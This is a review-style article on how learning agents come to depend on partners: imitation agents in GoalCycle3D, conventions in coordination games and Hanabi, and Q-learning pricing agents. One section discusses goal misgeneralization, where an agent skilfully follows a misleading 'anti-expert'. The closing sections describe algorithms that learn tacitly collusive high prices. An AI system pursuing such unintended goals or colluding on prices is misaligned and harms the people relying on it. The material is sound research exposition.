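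The metric also showed four phases of learning in a small, flat world with four spheres. The agent first learned to move around, with little change in its score. It then learned to follow the expert, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the route while the expert was hidden, and CT approached 1. Finally, CT fell towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent had learned to test the spheres and find the order itself. It then moved between the spheres more efficiently than the expert bot, which always passed through the centre of each sphere although touching the edge was enough.

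*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), a later account of the same work, describes following an expert as a step towards this independent skill. An agent trained without an expert never learned to experiment.

The full MEDAL-ADR agent never reached the last phase, by design. The team wanted an agent good at learning from others, so they kept the tasks hard enough for the expert to remain useful. ADR adjusted seven features of the tasks, such as world size and bot speed. It widened their ranges when CT exceeded 0.85 and narrowed them when CT fell below 0.75. Since a high CT requires a low solo score, this schedule favoured tasks that the agent could not do alone. The finished agent could not solve the game without a bot to show it the order.

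### Expert dropout

Expert dropout hides the expert from the agent during parts of an episode. At every step, the expert switches between visible and hidden with probability p. Episodes lasted 1,800 steps and p could range from 2/1800 to 40/1800, so the expert switched between 2 and 40 times per episode on average. An agent that only follows the expert gets little reward while the expert is hidden, so remembering the order increases its reward.

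To isolate the effect of dropout, the team trained ten agents with it and ten without, keeping everything else identical. The agents without dropout improved faster at first because they could always rely on the expert, but those with dropout reached a higher CT, both in training and on unseen five-sphere tasks.

Another test measured how long the memory lasted. The expert was present for 900 steps and then left for good, while the world and the order stayed the same. The MEDAL-ADR agent continued to score well for several more periods of 900 steps, although no training episode had lasted longer than 1,800 steps. An agent trained without dropout could not keep scoring well through even the first period after the expert left. That agent had also trained without ADR, so the gap between the two agents does not isolate the effect of dropout.

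In Goal Cycle's solo episodes, the agent has no demonstration to remember and has to explore. With dropout, which hides the expert halfway through an episode, the agent can do well by repeating what it saw. It therefore no longer needs the expert to stay, but it still gets the order of the goals from the expert.

### What a learner keeps

A learner's performance after an expert leaves also depends on what it learned from the expert. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of learner in a grid maze with four possible reward sites. None tried to infer the expert's goals or beliefs. Each learner spent ten episodes beside an expert and ten without it, and kept learning throughout. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each experiment.

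Some learners copied the expert's movements by mixing their own policy, at each step, with a rule that moved them closer to the expert's last position. Others added a bonus to their value estimate (Q-value) for any action they saw the expert take in a particular place. Both kinds of learner had model-free and model-based versions. The model-free versions updated Q-values from their own experience, while the model-based versions also learned which moves led where and used this to rehearse moves between real steps.

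All of these learners did better than solo learners while the expert was present. When it left, the model-free learners that had copied its movements did worse than model-free learners that had always been alone. Keßler and colleagues suggest that copying had kept the copiers close to the expert's routes, so they had poor estimates for the rest of the maze. Model-based learners that had copied movements kept improving and eventually overtook all the others. Learners that had used the bonus performed as well as before, even those without a model.

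Two features of the design probably made the collapse worse. The model-free copiers moved towards the expert as if there were no walls, while the model-based ones planned a way round them. The researchers also tuned the social learners' settings only for reward during the ten episodes with the expert, which favours relying heavily on the expert. Because the researchers built the copying rule into the learners, the experiment shows how copying affects learning, but not when reward alone would lead an agent to copy.

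In a second experiment, two of the rewards swapped places when the expert left, so part of what the learners had learned was no longer true. Scores dropped at first for every learner except the model-free one that had always been alone. All the model-based learners then recovered. The learners' situation here is closer to being misled, although the expert had been right before the swap and was no longer there to follow.

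### Imprecise and wrong demonstrations

The GoalCycle3D agent coped well with several changes of expert. Although it had trained only with bots, it could follow recordings of a human player, a team member who knew the correct order. Its CT with these recordings reached 0.85 in flat worlds with four spheres. Like the strangers who questioned Clever Hans, the human player differed in many ways from the agent's earlier partners but still had the right answer.

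The team also added random noise to the bot's movements, which had not happened in training. The agent could learn and remember the route with up to 30% noise, and it could still succeed by following the bot with 50%. Beyond that, the bot's behaviour no longer helped solve the task. At moderate noise, the bot wanders but still tends to reach the right spheres, so following it remains a good policy.

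When the bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept repeating the wrong route after the bot disappeared halfway through the episode. In another episode, the bot showed the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one. The agent switched too, even though it had already earned rewards from the correct order and could remember routes for longer than that. The team illustrated each case with a single episode, so these runs show that the failure can happen but not how often.

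### The anti-expert experiment

Shah and colleagues tested the same agent more systematically. They used worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres, and turned off dropout so that the partner was always visible. The partner was the usual expert, a bot that moved at random, or an anti-expert that always chose an incorrect next sphere. The agent played with each partner under 100 random seeds.

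The agent did about as well as the expert when it had one to follow. It kept following when the partner was unreliable, and following the anti-expert left it with a large negative total. Shah and colleagues note that an agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually finish with 0 or 1.

The agent could observe each penalty and would have lost little by acting on it. Under the rules of GoalCycle3D, a player that has just entered a wrong sphere can continue in either direction round the cycle, so two of the four other spheres would earn a point. If the agent had left its partner then and chosen one of those four at random, it would have had an even chance of earning a point.

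Dropout did not prepare the agent for a bot that goes the wrong way, because it changes only whether the bot is visible. ADR also varied the bot's speed, but every bot in training went the right way, as in the 80%/95% example with no anti-experts. Remembering a demonstration doesn't help either, because if the bot took a wrong route, the agent remembers that route.

Training may even have taught the agent to respond to penalties unhelpfully. With a near-perfect expert, the agent was usually penalised because it had strayed into the wrong sphere by itself, and the best response was to return to the expert. If the network learned this response, the agent would have reacted to penalties beside the anti-expert by moving back towards it, even though the anti-expert was their cause. None of the experiments tested this explanation.

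Mixing solo and social episodes in Goal Cycle would not necessarily have prevented the failure. It gives an agent a skill to fall back on, but the agent could still learn to explore when alone and follow whenever it has company. The colours offer some protection, because a partner that keeps making mistakes stays red. Ndousse and colleagues did not test their agents with a deliberately wrong partner.

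### Does the agent have a goal of imitating?

Shah and colleagues present the experiment as a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them towards a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which credits Rohin Shah with the term, distinguishes this from a badly specified reward, where the system scores highly while behaving in an unintended way. In this experiment, the reward was correct and the agent scored poorly. Shah and colleagues list the intended goal as navigating to rewarding points and the learned goal as imitating the demonstration. DeepMind's (2022) summary of the work likewise describes an agent that "competently pursues the goal" of following its partner.

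The main argument for this description is that the agent stayed competent when it followed the anti-expert. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, it crossed the terrain and tracked its partner as skilfully as before, which is why it could lose so many points. The episode in which the bot changed to a wrong order also supports the description, because an agent that used its partner only as a means to reward could have kept to the order that was already working.

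A simpler explanation is that the agent had never met a misleading partner. "Follow the bot" and "follow the bot as long as this earns reward" produce the same behaviour when the bot is always right, so training did not favour the second rule. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) states more generally that goal misgeneralization requires either training that is not diverse enough or a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but differs from it later.

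The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, even if the system doesn't represent the goal or want anything. On this definition, "imitate the demonstration" summarises what the agent does, while the lack of misleading partners explains how it came to do it. Calling imitation the agent's goal in a stronger sense would require evidence that the agent had a stable aim beyond the habits its training rewarded.

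Results from another task suggest caution about that stronger sense, because an agent's apparent goal can depend on an arbitrary detail of how its network recognises things. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agents generally went to the gem, as though their goal had been the colour. But changing only the random seed used in training could produce an agent that preferred the shape. The paper traces the difference to which colour channel of the image the agent had learned to use to detect its target.

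It is also debatable whether the anti-expert case meets the full definition. Shah and colleagues require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would enable it to do the task well. The MEDAL-ADR agent could navigate but could not find the order without a correct demonstration, so its failure with the anti-expert may reflect a missing skill as well as a misdirected one. The agent in the smaller world went from following to experimenting, which suggests that the MEDAL-ADR agent might learn the skill with a little tuning, but Shah and colleagues do not report testing this.

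One advantage of this case as evidence is that it arose in an agent that a different team had built to learn from others, whereas many examples of goal misgeneralization come from environments that researchers designed to produce it. The post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that it took "no coaxing at all". However, the evidence still comes from one trained agent in one family of tasks.

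Bhoopchand and colleagues propose, but did not test, training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to follow and when to explore. Shah and colleagues found support for the general idea in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. Agents trained on the normal game ran to the right and typically ignored a coin placed elsewhere. When the coin's position varied within the last 20% of the level during training, agents learned to collect it wherever it was. This modest variety was enough in CoinRun, but a coin in a new place is easier to notice than a partner that is no longer right.

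*Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) examines whom to learn from in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. It argues that a learner can lose less reward by identifying partial expertise, where another agent is worth copying in some respects but not others. The GoalCycle3D agent had no opportunity to learn this distinction, because every partner it trained with knew the whole order.

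## Conventions that replace observation

Agents can depend on one another even when none of them knows more than the rest. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players who each pull one of four levers without seeing the other's choice. They score 1 if both pull the same good lever and 0 otherwise. Any two players who know the task will agree if only one lever is good. If two are good, different pairs may settle on different levers as they practise together. When both habits are equally common, players from different pairs match only half the time. Shih and colleagues call the choice of the only good lever rule-dependent and the choice between two good ones convention-dependent.

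### The Prediction Game

In Tessera and colleagues' prediction game, four agents that see only their neighbours' previous actions share a reward for anticipating one another. Each has four actions to choose from, and the reward at each step is

R = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_i 1[â_−i = ã_−i]

N is the number of agents, â_−i stands for agent i's predictions of the other agents' actions, and ã_−i stands for the actions they took. The bracket equals 1 when the prediction matches the action and 0 otherwise.

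Tessera and colleagues intended the reward to make agents model one another, but agents can also raise it by being easy to predict. Suppose that early in training one agent happens to choose action 2 in 30% of steps instead of 25%. The others then earn slightly more by predicting 2. Once they do, the agent earns more by choosing 2, because it shares the reward for their accuracy. The two changes can reinforce each other until the agent always chooses 2 and the others always predict it, although action 2 was no better than the rest. When all four agents have such habits, each one repeats its own action at every step, so observing its last action gives its neighbours no new information.

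The blind agents show that a convention can work without observation or memory. A blind feed-forward network has no memory and gets the same empty input at every step, so it must produce the same action probabilities each time. The most predictable thing it can do is repeat one action. A blind recurrent network, which has memory, could in principle learn a timed sequence of actions, but it scored no better.

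| Type of agent | All four trained together | Two replaced by scripted players |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind recurrent | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind feed-forward | 9.23 | 4.62 |

After the replacement, the confidence intervals of all four types overlap.

Guessing the scripted players' actions would produce a fall to about half, if the return counts only the learners' predictions. Each learner can still predict the habit of its one partner from training, and has a one in four chance of being right about each of the two scripted players, so its expected accuracy is (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = ½. The sighted agents could have done better by simply predicting that a scripted neighbour would repeat its last action. Each had at least one such neighbour, and the scripted players repeat an action for several steps before changing it. If a neighbour changes every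 third step, this rule is right two times in three.

Agents can form a convention without reasoning about one another. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), 24 agents foraged in a grid world for berries of five colours, which they could replant in any colour. Berries ripened faster when more of them shared a colour. Each agent got a reward of 2 for eating its favourite colour and 1 for any other. The agents learned only by adjusting their estimates of what each action was worth, yet they came to coordinate on a colour, even when this meant working against their own favourite. Köster and colleagues compare such habits to the rhythm of two people rowing a boat, who have to find a new rhythm by trial and error if the wind changes.

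### Partners that do not adapt

The agents that learned from scratch beside two scripted players faced a pattern they could work out. At step t, scripted player i takes the action

a(t) = (i + ⌊t/k⌋ + φ) mod 4

where k is how many steps it repeats each action, ⌊t/k⌋ is t/k rounded down, and φ is a starting offset drawn at random in every episode. With k = 3 and φ = 1, player 0 produces 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and then starts again.

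These players ignore everyone else, so the learners cannot establish a convention with them. A blind learner cannot find out where the cycle began. A memoryless learner sees a neighbour's last action but not how long the neighbour has been repeating it, so it cannot tell whether a change is due. A recurrent learner, which has memory, can count the repetitions. Consistent with this, memoryless agents did worse than recurrent ones, and blind agents failed to model the scripted players.

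### Is the benchmark at fault?

Both experiments used the same networks and learning algorithm, and only the partners differed. Tessera and colleagues conclude that when agents can succeed through a convention, researchers should re-examine the benchmark rather than the algorithm. They call for tasks in which agents have to use their observations and remember what others have done.

The experiment shows that these learners could observe and remember, but it is weaker evidence that the benchmark alone is to blame. Training methods such as Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning discourage conventions without changing the game, so the choice of algorithm matters too. The effects of the game and the algorithm are hard to separate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Agents with and without memory scored about the same, and Tessera and colleagues first took this to mean that the game does not adequately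 test memory. Their later audit of 37 scenarios, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, also found no significant difference in Hanabi, but attributed this to the two algorithms' failure to use memory well. They also warn that stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results for the same scenarios.

It is also unclear whether the retrained agents would play well with partners that do not move through a cycle. They learned to observe partners that do, and their results come from play with partners of that kind.

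A convention may not be a fault if the team will never change. The audit tested memoryless policies in two small tasks while adding noise to their observations, up to half of each observation's normal variation. Performance fell more in Simple Spread, where agents have to cover different landmarks, than in Simple Reference. The policies' actions also depended more on observations in Simple Spread. Two tasks are not much evidence, but the results fit the idea that noisy observations do less harm to agents that rely little on them.

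### StarCraft and simulated robots

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was for years among the most popular tests of cooperative learning. It has 14 scenarios, or maps, in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one army unit, and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in program. Units see only part of the battlefield, so the task appears to require agents to watch the enemy and each other.

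To test whether agents need their observations, *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained open-loop policies, which receive only the time step and the agent's identity number. If every battle starts the same way and the same actions always have the same results, such a policy can be optimal, because the team only has to replay a fixed sequence of moves. Each unit then depends on its teammates being in the expected place at the expected step, and on the enemy reacting as it did in training.

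On several maps, open-loop policies trained with the learning algorithm MAPPO did as well as policies that received observations. On others they did clearly worse but still won often. QMIX, another algorithm, learned good open-loop policies on some of the maps where MAPPO had struggled. Open-loop policies failed with both algorithms on only four maps. One of these, corridor, requires six units to block a narrow passage against 24 enemies.

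However, these blind policies still had some information about where enemies were. Like the sighted policies, they received a list of currently available actions, and the list includes attacking an enemy only when that enemy is within range.

In a separate experiment, Ellis and colleagues hid every feature of the battlefield from a network and trained it to reproduce the value estimates of a successful QMIX team. Its error was between 5% and 10% of the average value for most of an episode, so it could estimate roughly how well a battle was going from the time step alone.

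Ellis and colleagues' redesign, SMACv2, draws each team's unit types at random and varies where the units start. In some battles the two armies start in mirrored positions, and in others the enemy surrounds the team. An agent's unit type and starting position are therefore no longer predictable. SMACv2 also replaces the uniform sight and attack ranges with ones closer to those in the real game. Open-loop policies failed to learn a good strategy on any of the new maps, including those where agents that received observations often won.

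Random starts force agents to look at the battlefield, but not necessarily to learn from their teammates. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version that hides each enemy from every agent except the first to spot it. The others have to infer the enemy's position from that agent's actions. Both algorithms struggled in this version, although they came close to solving some of the same battles when every agent could see the enemies within its range.

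The later audit complicates this account. Using SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC, it found that memory improved results on all nine original-style maps and all three redesigned ones. Even if a fixed sequence is enough to win a map, agents with sight and memory may not learn one. The audit also found that one agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's actions on two thirds of the maps in each version. The redesign may therefore not have made teammates' information matter more, though the comparison is rough because it includes only three redesigned maps.

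Tessera and colleagues went further than Ellis and colleagues by removing the time step as well. They used MABrax, in which several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body and must work together to move it forward. Each agent normally senses the angles and speeds of its own joints and of those next to it. Agents that received no observations still earned non-trivial returns in several of the five robot set-ups, so a moderate score on these robots is poor evidence that an agent takes account of the others. This result is weaker than the StarCraft one, where open-loop teams matched teams with observations on some maps, and a moderate return does not prove that the agents without observations were working together.

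### Hints in Hanabi

Agents can also watch each other closely and still depend on a convention. In Hanabi, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds four or five cards and can see every hand except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one player's hand that match it. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and the team regains one by discarding a card or completing a stack. If a player plays a card that does not fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Each card on the stacks scores a point, for a maximum of 25, and under the published rules a team that loses all its lives scores 0.

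Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that players can give at most 29 hints in a game. This is too few to convey both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams use hints to convey more than their literal content. The literal content would be true even if the partner had chosen the hint at random, but any further information comes from the partner's choice of that hint over others.

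Some of this extra meaning is easy to work out. If the 1s of some colours are already on the table, most players who hear "your leftmost card is a two" will assume that the card is playable, according to *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020). Otherwise there would be little reason to spend a token on the hint. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners make such inferences in their first game.

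Other meanings are arbitrary. In an example cited by Shih and colleagues, agents trained with the Bayesian Action Decoder used a hint about red or yellow to mean that the other player's newest card was playable. Nothing in the rules connects those colours with that position, so a newcomer could not work out the meaning from the hint.

### A two-clue code

A smaller game shows how training can produce such a code. A player holds a red card, a blue card and two white cards, which are the newest and oldest in the hand. One of the white cards is playable, and it is equally likely to be either. The partner can see which it is but may only say "red" or "blue". Taken literally, neither clue helps the player choose between the white cards.

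Let p be the probability that the partner says "red" when the newest card is playable, and q the probability that it says "red" when the oldest is. Let u be the probability that the player responds to "red" by playing the newest card, and v the probability that it does so after "blue". Otherwise it plays the oldest. The chance of playing the right card is then

½ + ½ · (p − q)(u − v)

The team succeeds half the time if the partner's clues do not depend on the cards, because p then equals q, or if the player ignores the clues, because u then equals v. If both are true, neither agent can raise the success rate alone, because clues help only when they carry information and the player responds to them.

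Random variation breaks the deadlock. If p − q and u − v both happen to be 0.1, the team succeeds 50.5% of the time, and increasing either difference raises this further. Training can push both towards 1, where "red" means "play the newest" and "blue" means "play the oldest". If both differences happen to start at −0.1, their product is the same, but training pushes them towards −1 and produces the reversed code, which also makes the team right every time.

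If a partner who uses one code joins a player who uses the other, (p − q)(u − v) is −1 and the team is wrong every time. The player still reads the clues with its old partner's probabilities, so it is certain of the wrong card. A player who ignored the clues would be right half the time.

### Different codes from separate training

Hanabi offers far more room for such accidents. The five colours can be renamed in 120 ways without changing the game, so a code that gives colours arbitrary meanings works equally well with those meanings swapped. Agents that train together can settle on any version. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) compared how separately trained agents responded to each hint. One agent named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in the hand, but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play the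 second card". Such disagreements help to explain why Hanabi agents score so poorly with unfamiliar partners.

Agents can also develop arbitrary codes that do not depend on colour names. Hu and colleagues used Other-Play, which swaps colours during training, to prevent agents from giving individual colours private meanings. One of the resulting agents still used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card". Swapping colours does not disrupt this code because it treats all colours alike.

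A test with blind agents would not detect reliance on a private code in Hanabi, because a player that received no observations could not read the code. Tessera and colleagues describe Hanabi as a game that requires grounded policies, meaning policies based on observation, because the agents' actions depended heavily on what they observed. A policy that reads a private code also counts as grounded in this sense, but the code stops being valid evidence when the partner changes.

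Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, look for codes without changing the partner. For every card played, they calculate the exact chance that it would fail given only the literal hints and the visible cards, then subtract the actual failure rate. The difference, which they call the convention gap, was 1.6 percentage points for agents trained to read hints literally, 21.7 for related agents trained to read more into them, and 26.2 for people on an online Hanabi site whose community teaches a written system of conventions. The gap does not measure skill, since the agents with a gap of 21.7 averaged 24.2 points and the people 18.5. Nor does it prove that a code exists, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces a gap.

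The people's advantage came mostly from hints that pointed to a card other than the ones named, as in the two-clue game. After a colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61 percentage points for people and 14 for the agents. Such plays made up only 2.6% of the people's plays and 0.3% of the agents'.

Fukushima and Puphal also prevented agents from playing cards in situations where the gap was large. Blocking plays in one situation lowered the score only slightly, because agents made some of those plays in other situations instead. Blocking several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, whereas the losses from blocking each situation separately added up to 0.77.

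## Strategies fitted to one rival

Competing agents can also form habits that work only between them. Economists have found examples in simulated markets, where two learning agents often end up charging high prices without communicating. When a new rival replaces one of them, prices usually fall. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent can train to exploit an agent's habits.

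### A simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products. Both set a price at the same time in every period. Each unit costs 1 to make, and firm i sells

q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Firm i's profit is (p_i − 1)q_i.

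If both firms charge about 1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price, and each firm earns 0.22. Their combined profit is highest at about 1.92, the monopoly price, where each earns 0.34. If one firm then cut its price to 1.65, it would earn 0.41 for that period, a gain of 0.07, and the other would earn 0.19. That gain is lost if the rival responds by cutting its own price, because even one later period at the competitive price costs the firm 0.11.

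Each firm's agent chooses from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its state is the last pair of prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The agents use Q-learning with a table of Q-values. After charging price a in state s, an agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit it has just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices and α is the learning rate. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and the discount factor γ was 0.95. The agents chose prices at random at first, but the probability of a random choice had fallen to about 2% after a million periods. Training ended when neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

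Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0 if the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. It averaged 0.85 over 1,000 training sessions.

High profits could mean that the agents had failed to learn to undercut. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. To look for punishment, the researchers forced one agent to undercut for a single period and then let both agents follow their learned policies. The other agent lowered its price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the other agent cut to about 1.54 whether the undercut had been large or small. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that undercut ended up worse off.

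Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish. When agents gave little weight to future profits, their profit gain fell as low as 16%. This result supported the conclusion, because a threat of lower profits later should not influence such agents. After small undercuts, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. This also seemed to fit, since the researchers thought it would be hard to explain if the system were just returning mechanically to its resting point.

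### Re-matching the agents

Calvano and colleagues also took agents that had finished learning and paired them with new rivals. They let the agents keep learning but switched off random exploration. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so they described coordination as almost completely specific to the pair. The profit gain then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time.

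The agents were still learning, so it is hard to tell what they had kept from their first pairing. They may have recovered quickly because their old tables contained something useful. But the lack of exploration may also explain the fast recovery, since in the original sessions the agents settled only once random pricing had almost stopped.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) separated the two by switching learning off. They trained pairs of agents in the same kind of market with 20 prices, at eight levels of production cost. The agents had average profit gains of between 70% and 87% against the rivals they had trained with. The researchers then paired agents from training runs that differed only in their random seed. Profits fell to about the competitive level, and more periods of play did not raise them. When the researchers switched learning back on,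 the agents regained much of the profit, but only after many more periods.

When a new rival also had different costs, the profit gain fell by 72% on average. The market's design made the change in costs fairly mild, because the competitive and monopoly profits were the same at every cost level and only the prices that produced them changed.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each policy had adapted too closely to one rival. Two pairs of agents may settle on the same high price but respond differently to every other combination of prices. When an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, their responses may never bring them both to that price. When the researchers matched agents from two pairs that had settled on the same price, the agents reached several different outcomes depending on where they started, and none was the high price they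 had both charged before.

### Hiding the rival's price

Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each agent see only its own last price, not its rival's. Profits with new rivals were now almost identical to profits in training.

In the original market, a frozen agent's next price is f(own last price, rival's last price), so a new rival can lead it into states it rarely met in training. If the agent can't see the rival's price, its next price is f(own last price), and the rival can't change what it charges. If f leads to the same high price from every starting point, the agent will end up charging that price against any rival.

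Hiding the other players did not have this effect in the prediction game, because each agent had to predict another's exact action. Two firms don't need to match so precisely, because each earns a good profit as long as the other's price is high.

However, an agent that can't see its rival can't punish undercutting and would go on charging the same price. This design therefore keeps prices high only if the other firms use a similar one. It produced high profits only in some markets, mainly those with higher costs. Letting the agents continue to learn against new rivals lowered their profits.

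### An audit of the punishment claim

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and then examined the frozen policies. On a collusion index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.669, a price of about 1.78. In 2,000 random matchings between agents from different pairs, the average was 0.134, a price of about 1.53. It was similar, at 0.138, when the agents came from different pairs that had settled on the same price.

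| Test | Learning after re-matching | With the original rival | With a new rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues (profit) | On | 85% | About 20%, then a partial recovery |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues (profit) | Off | 70% to 87% | About 0% |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (price) | Off | 67% | 13% |

In the original pairs, the response to undercutting looked the same as in the earlier study. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both agents returned to their old behaviour in 1,006.

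The researchers then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for a period. This is the opposite of undercutting and benefits the rival. Yet in 960 pairs the rival lowered its price, to about 1.51 on average, before both agents returned to normal. Epivent and Lambin had found the same response in 2024. The response could still be punishment, because a rule can penalise any departure from an agreed price. But it makes a price cut after a disturbance poor evidence that the agent is responding to undercutting in particular.

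Prices return to their high level because most pairs of policies have only one long-run outcome. Once both policies are frozen, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so play must eventually repeat a state. From then on it stays at one pair of prices or goes round a fixed cycle, and either outcome is called an attractor. Of the 1,024 pairs of policies, 914 had only one attractor, so they would return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

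Calvano and colleagues had found much the same thing, with 92% of their sessions returning to the usual prices from any state. They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to resume cooperation. The finding also makes their argument about small undercuts less persuasive. Each state can lead to any other, so a path back to the attractor may pass through lower prices even if no agent is punishing another.

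Trained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 99.2% of trials and took about five periods on average, while pairs with random tables returned in 70.4% and took 14. Trained pairs were also more likely to return to high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that each pair had learned a way to return quickly to its own prices, which was of no use when its members faced other rivals.

They also paired each agent with a scripted rival that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, and then charged the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 undercut this rival within four periods and never returned to cooperation. This shows that the policies transferred poorly, but it is weaker evidence about punishment, because an agent might punish a rival's undercutting and still fail to recognise that an unfamiliar rival would punish its own.

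To check that the tables could hold a real punishment rule, the researchers wrote two into them by hand. Both worked as intended, so the absence of a clear rule is due to the training process, not the size of the table.

### Whether undercutting pays

Punishment can keep prices high only if it makes undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that an agent that undercut for one period and then returned to its usual policy lost money in 946 of the 1,024 pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 at first but later lost 0.208 in discounted profit. This agrees with the original study.

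But a firm that undercut would not have to stop after one period. With the rival's policy frozen, choosing the best series of prices is an ordinary single-agent problem with 225 states. Dynamic programming solves it exactly, taking every reaction of the rival into account. Switching to this best response raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average (median 16.2%, maximum 93.7%). Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing the best response to their rival, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

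These figures seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that both agents were playing a best response in about half their sessions and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure measures what an agent could gain by changing one price and then following its old policy, while theirs measures what it could gain by changing every later price too. Differences in training may also explain part of the gap. Most pairs in the newer study trained for a fixed two million steps. In five pairs that trained until their policies stopped changing, as in the original study, the average gain was 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to give a reliable general estimate.

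The agents miss these gains because they rarely try the prices that would reveal them. As exploration declines, they mostly play a few pairs of prices, and their estimates for other states are based on few visits. As in policy confounding, an agent's own behaviour limits what it can learn. If this explanation is right, a finer set of prices should weaken coordination, because the same amount of exploration must cover more states. With training time held constant, the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices, but they trained their agents until the policies settled, so the effect may depend on the length of training.

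The punishment claim is partly right, because the rival's reaction makes a brief undercut unprofitable in most pairs. But it doesn't make all undercutting unprofitable, so it can't explain why the prices stay high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms have merely failed to find an undercut that would pay. By this definition, the collusion in these pairs looks genuine when tested only with a brief undercut, but the most profitable undercut makes it look spurious.

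The finding applies to one algorithm in one simulated market, and Q-learning can produce real punishment elsewhere. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used an agent from a market with six possible prices, from 0 to 5, where the cheaper firm sells to all 60 customers. The agent had learned to charge the monopoly price of 4 if both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and to charge 1 otherwise. Two such agents earn 120 each per round. A firm that undercuts at 3 earns 180 once, but then only 30 in the next round if both firms charge 1, so over two rounds it gets 210 instead of 240. No strategy could earn more against the agent than a copy of the agent did.

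This rule is simple enough for separately trained agents to share, and Normann and colleagues report that it also sustains high prices with other reinforcement learning algorithms. The smaller market has 36 states instead of 225, which may have made the rule easier to learn, but Normann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Competition policy

Competition law in most countries forbids firms to agree on prices but allows tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement. Calvano and colleagues warned that pricing algorithms could make tacit collusion more common. They also pointed out that authorities can test an algorithm, but not a human manager, in a simulated market.

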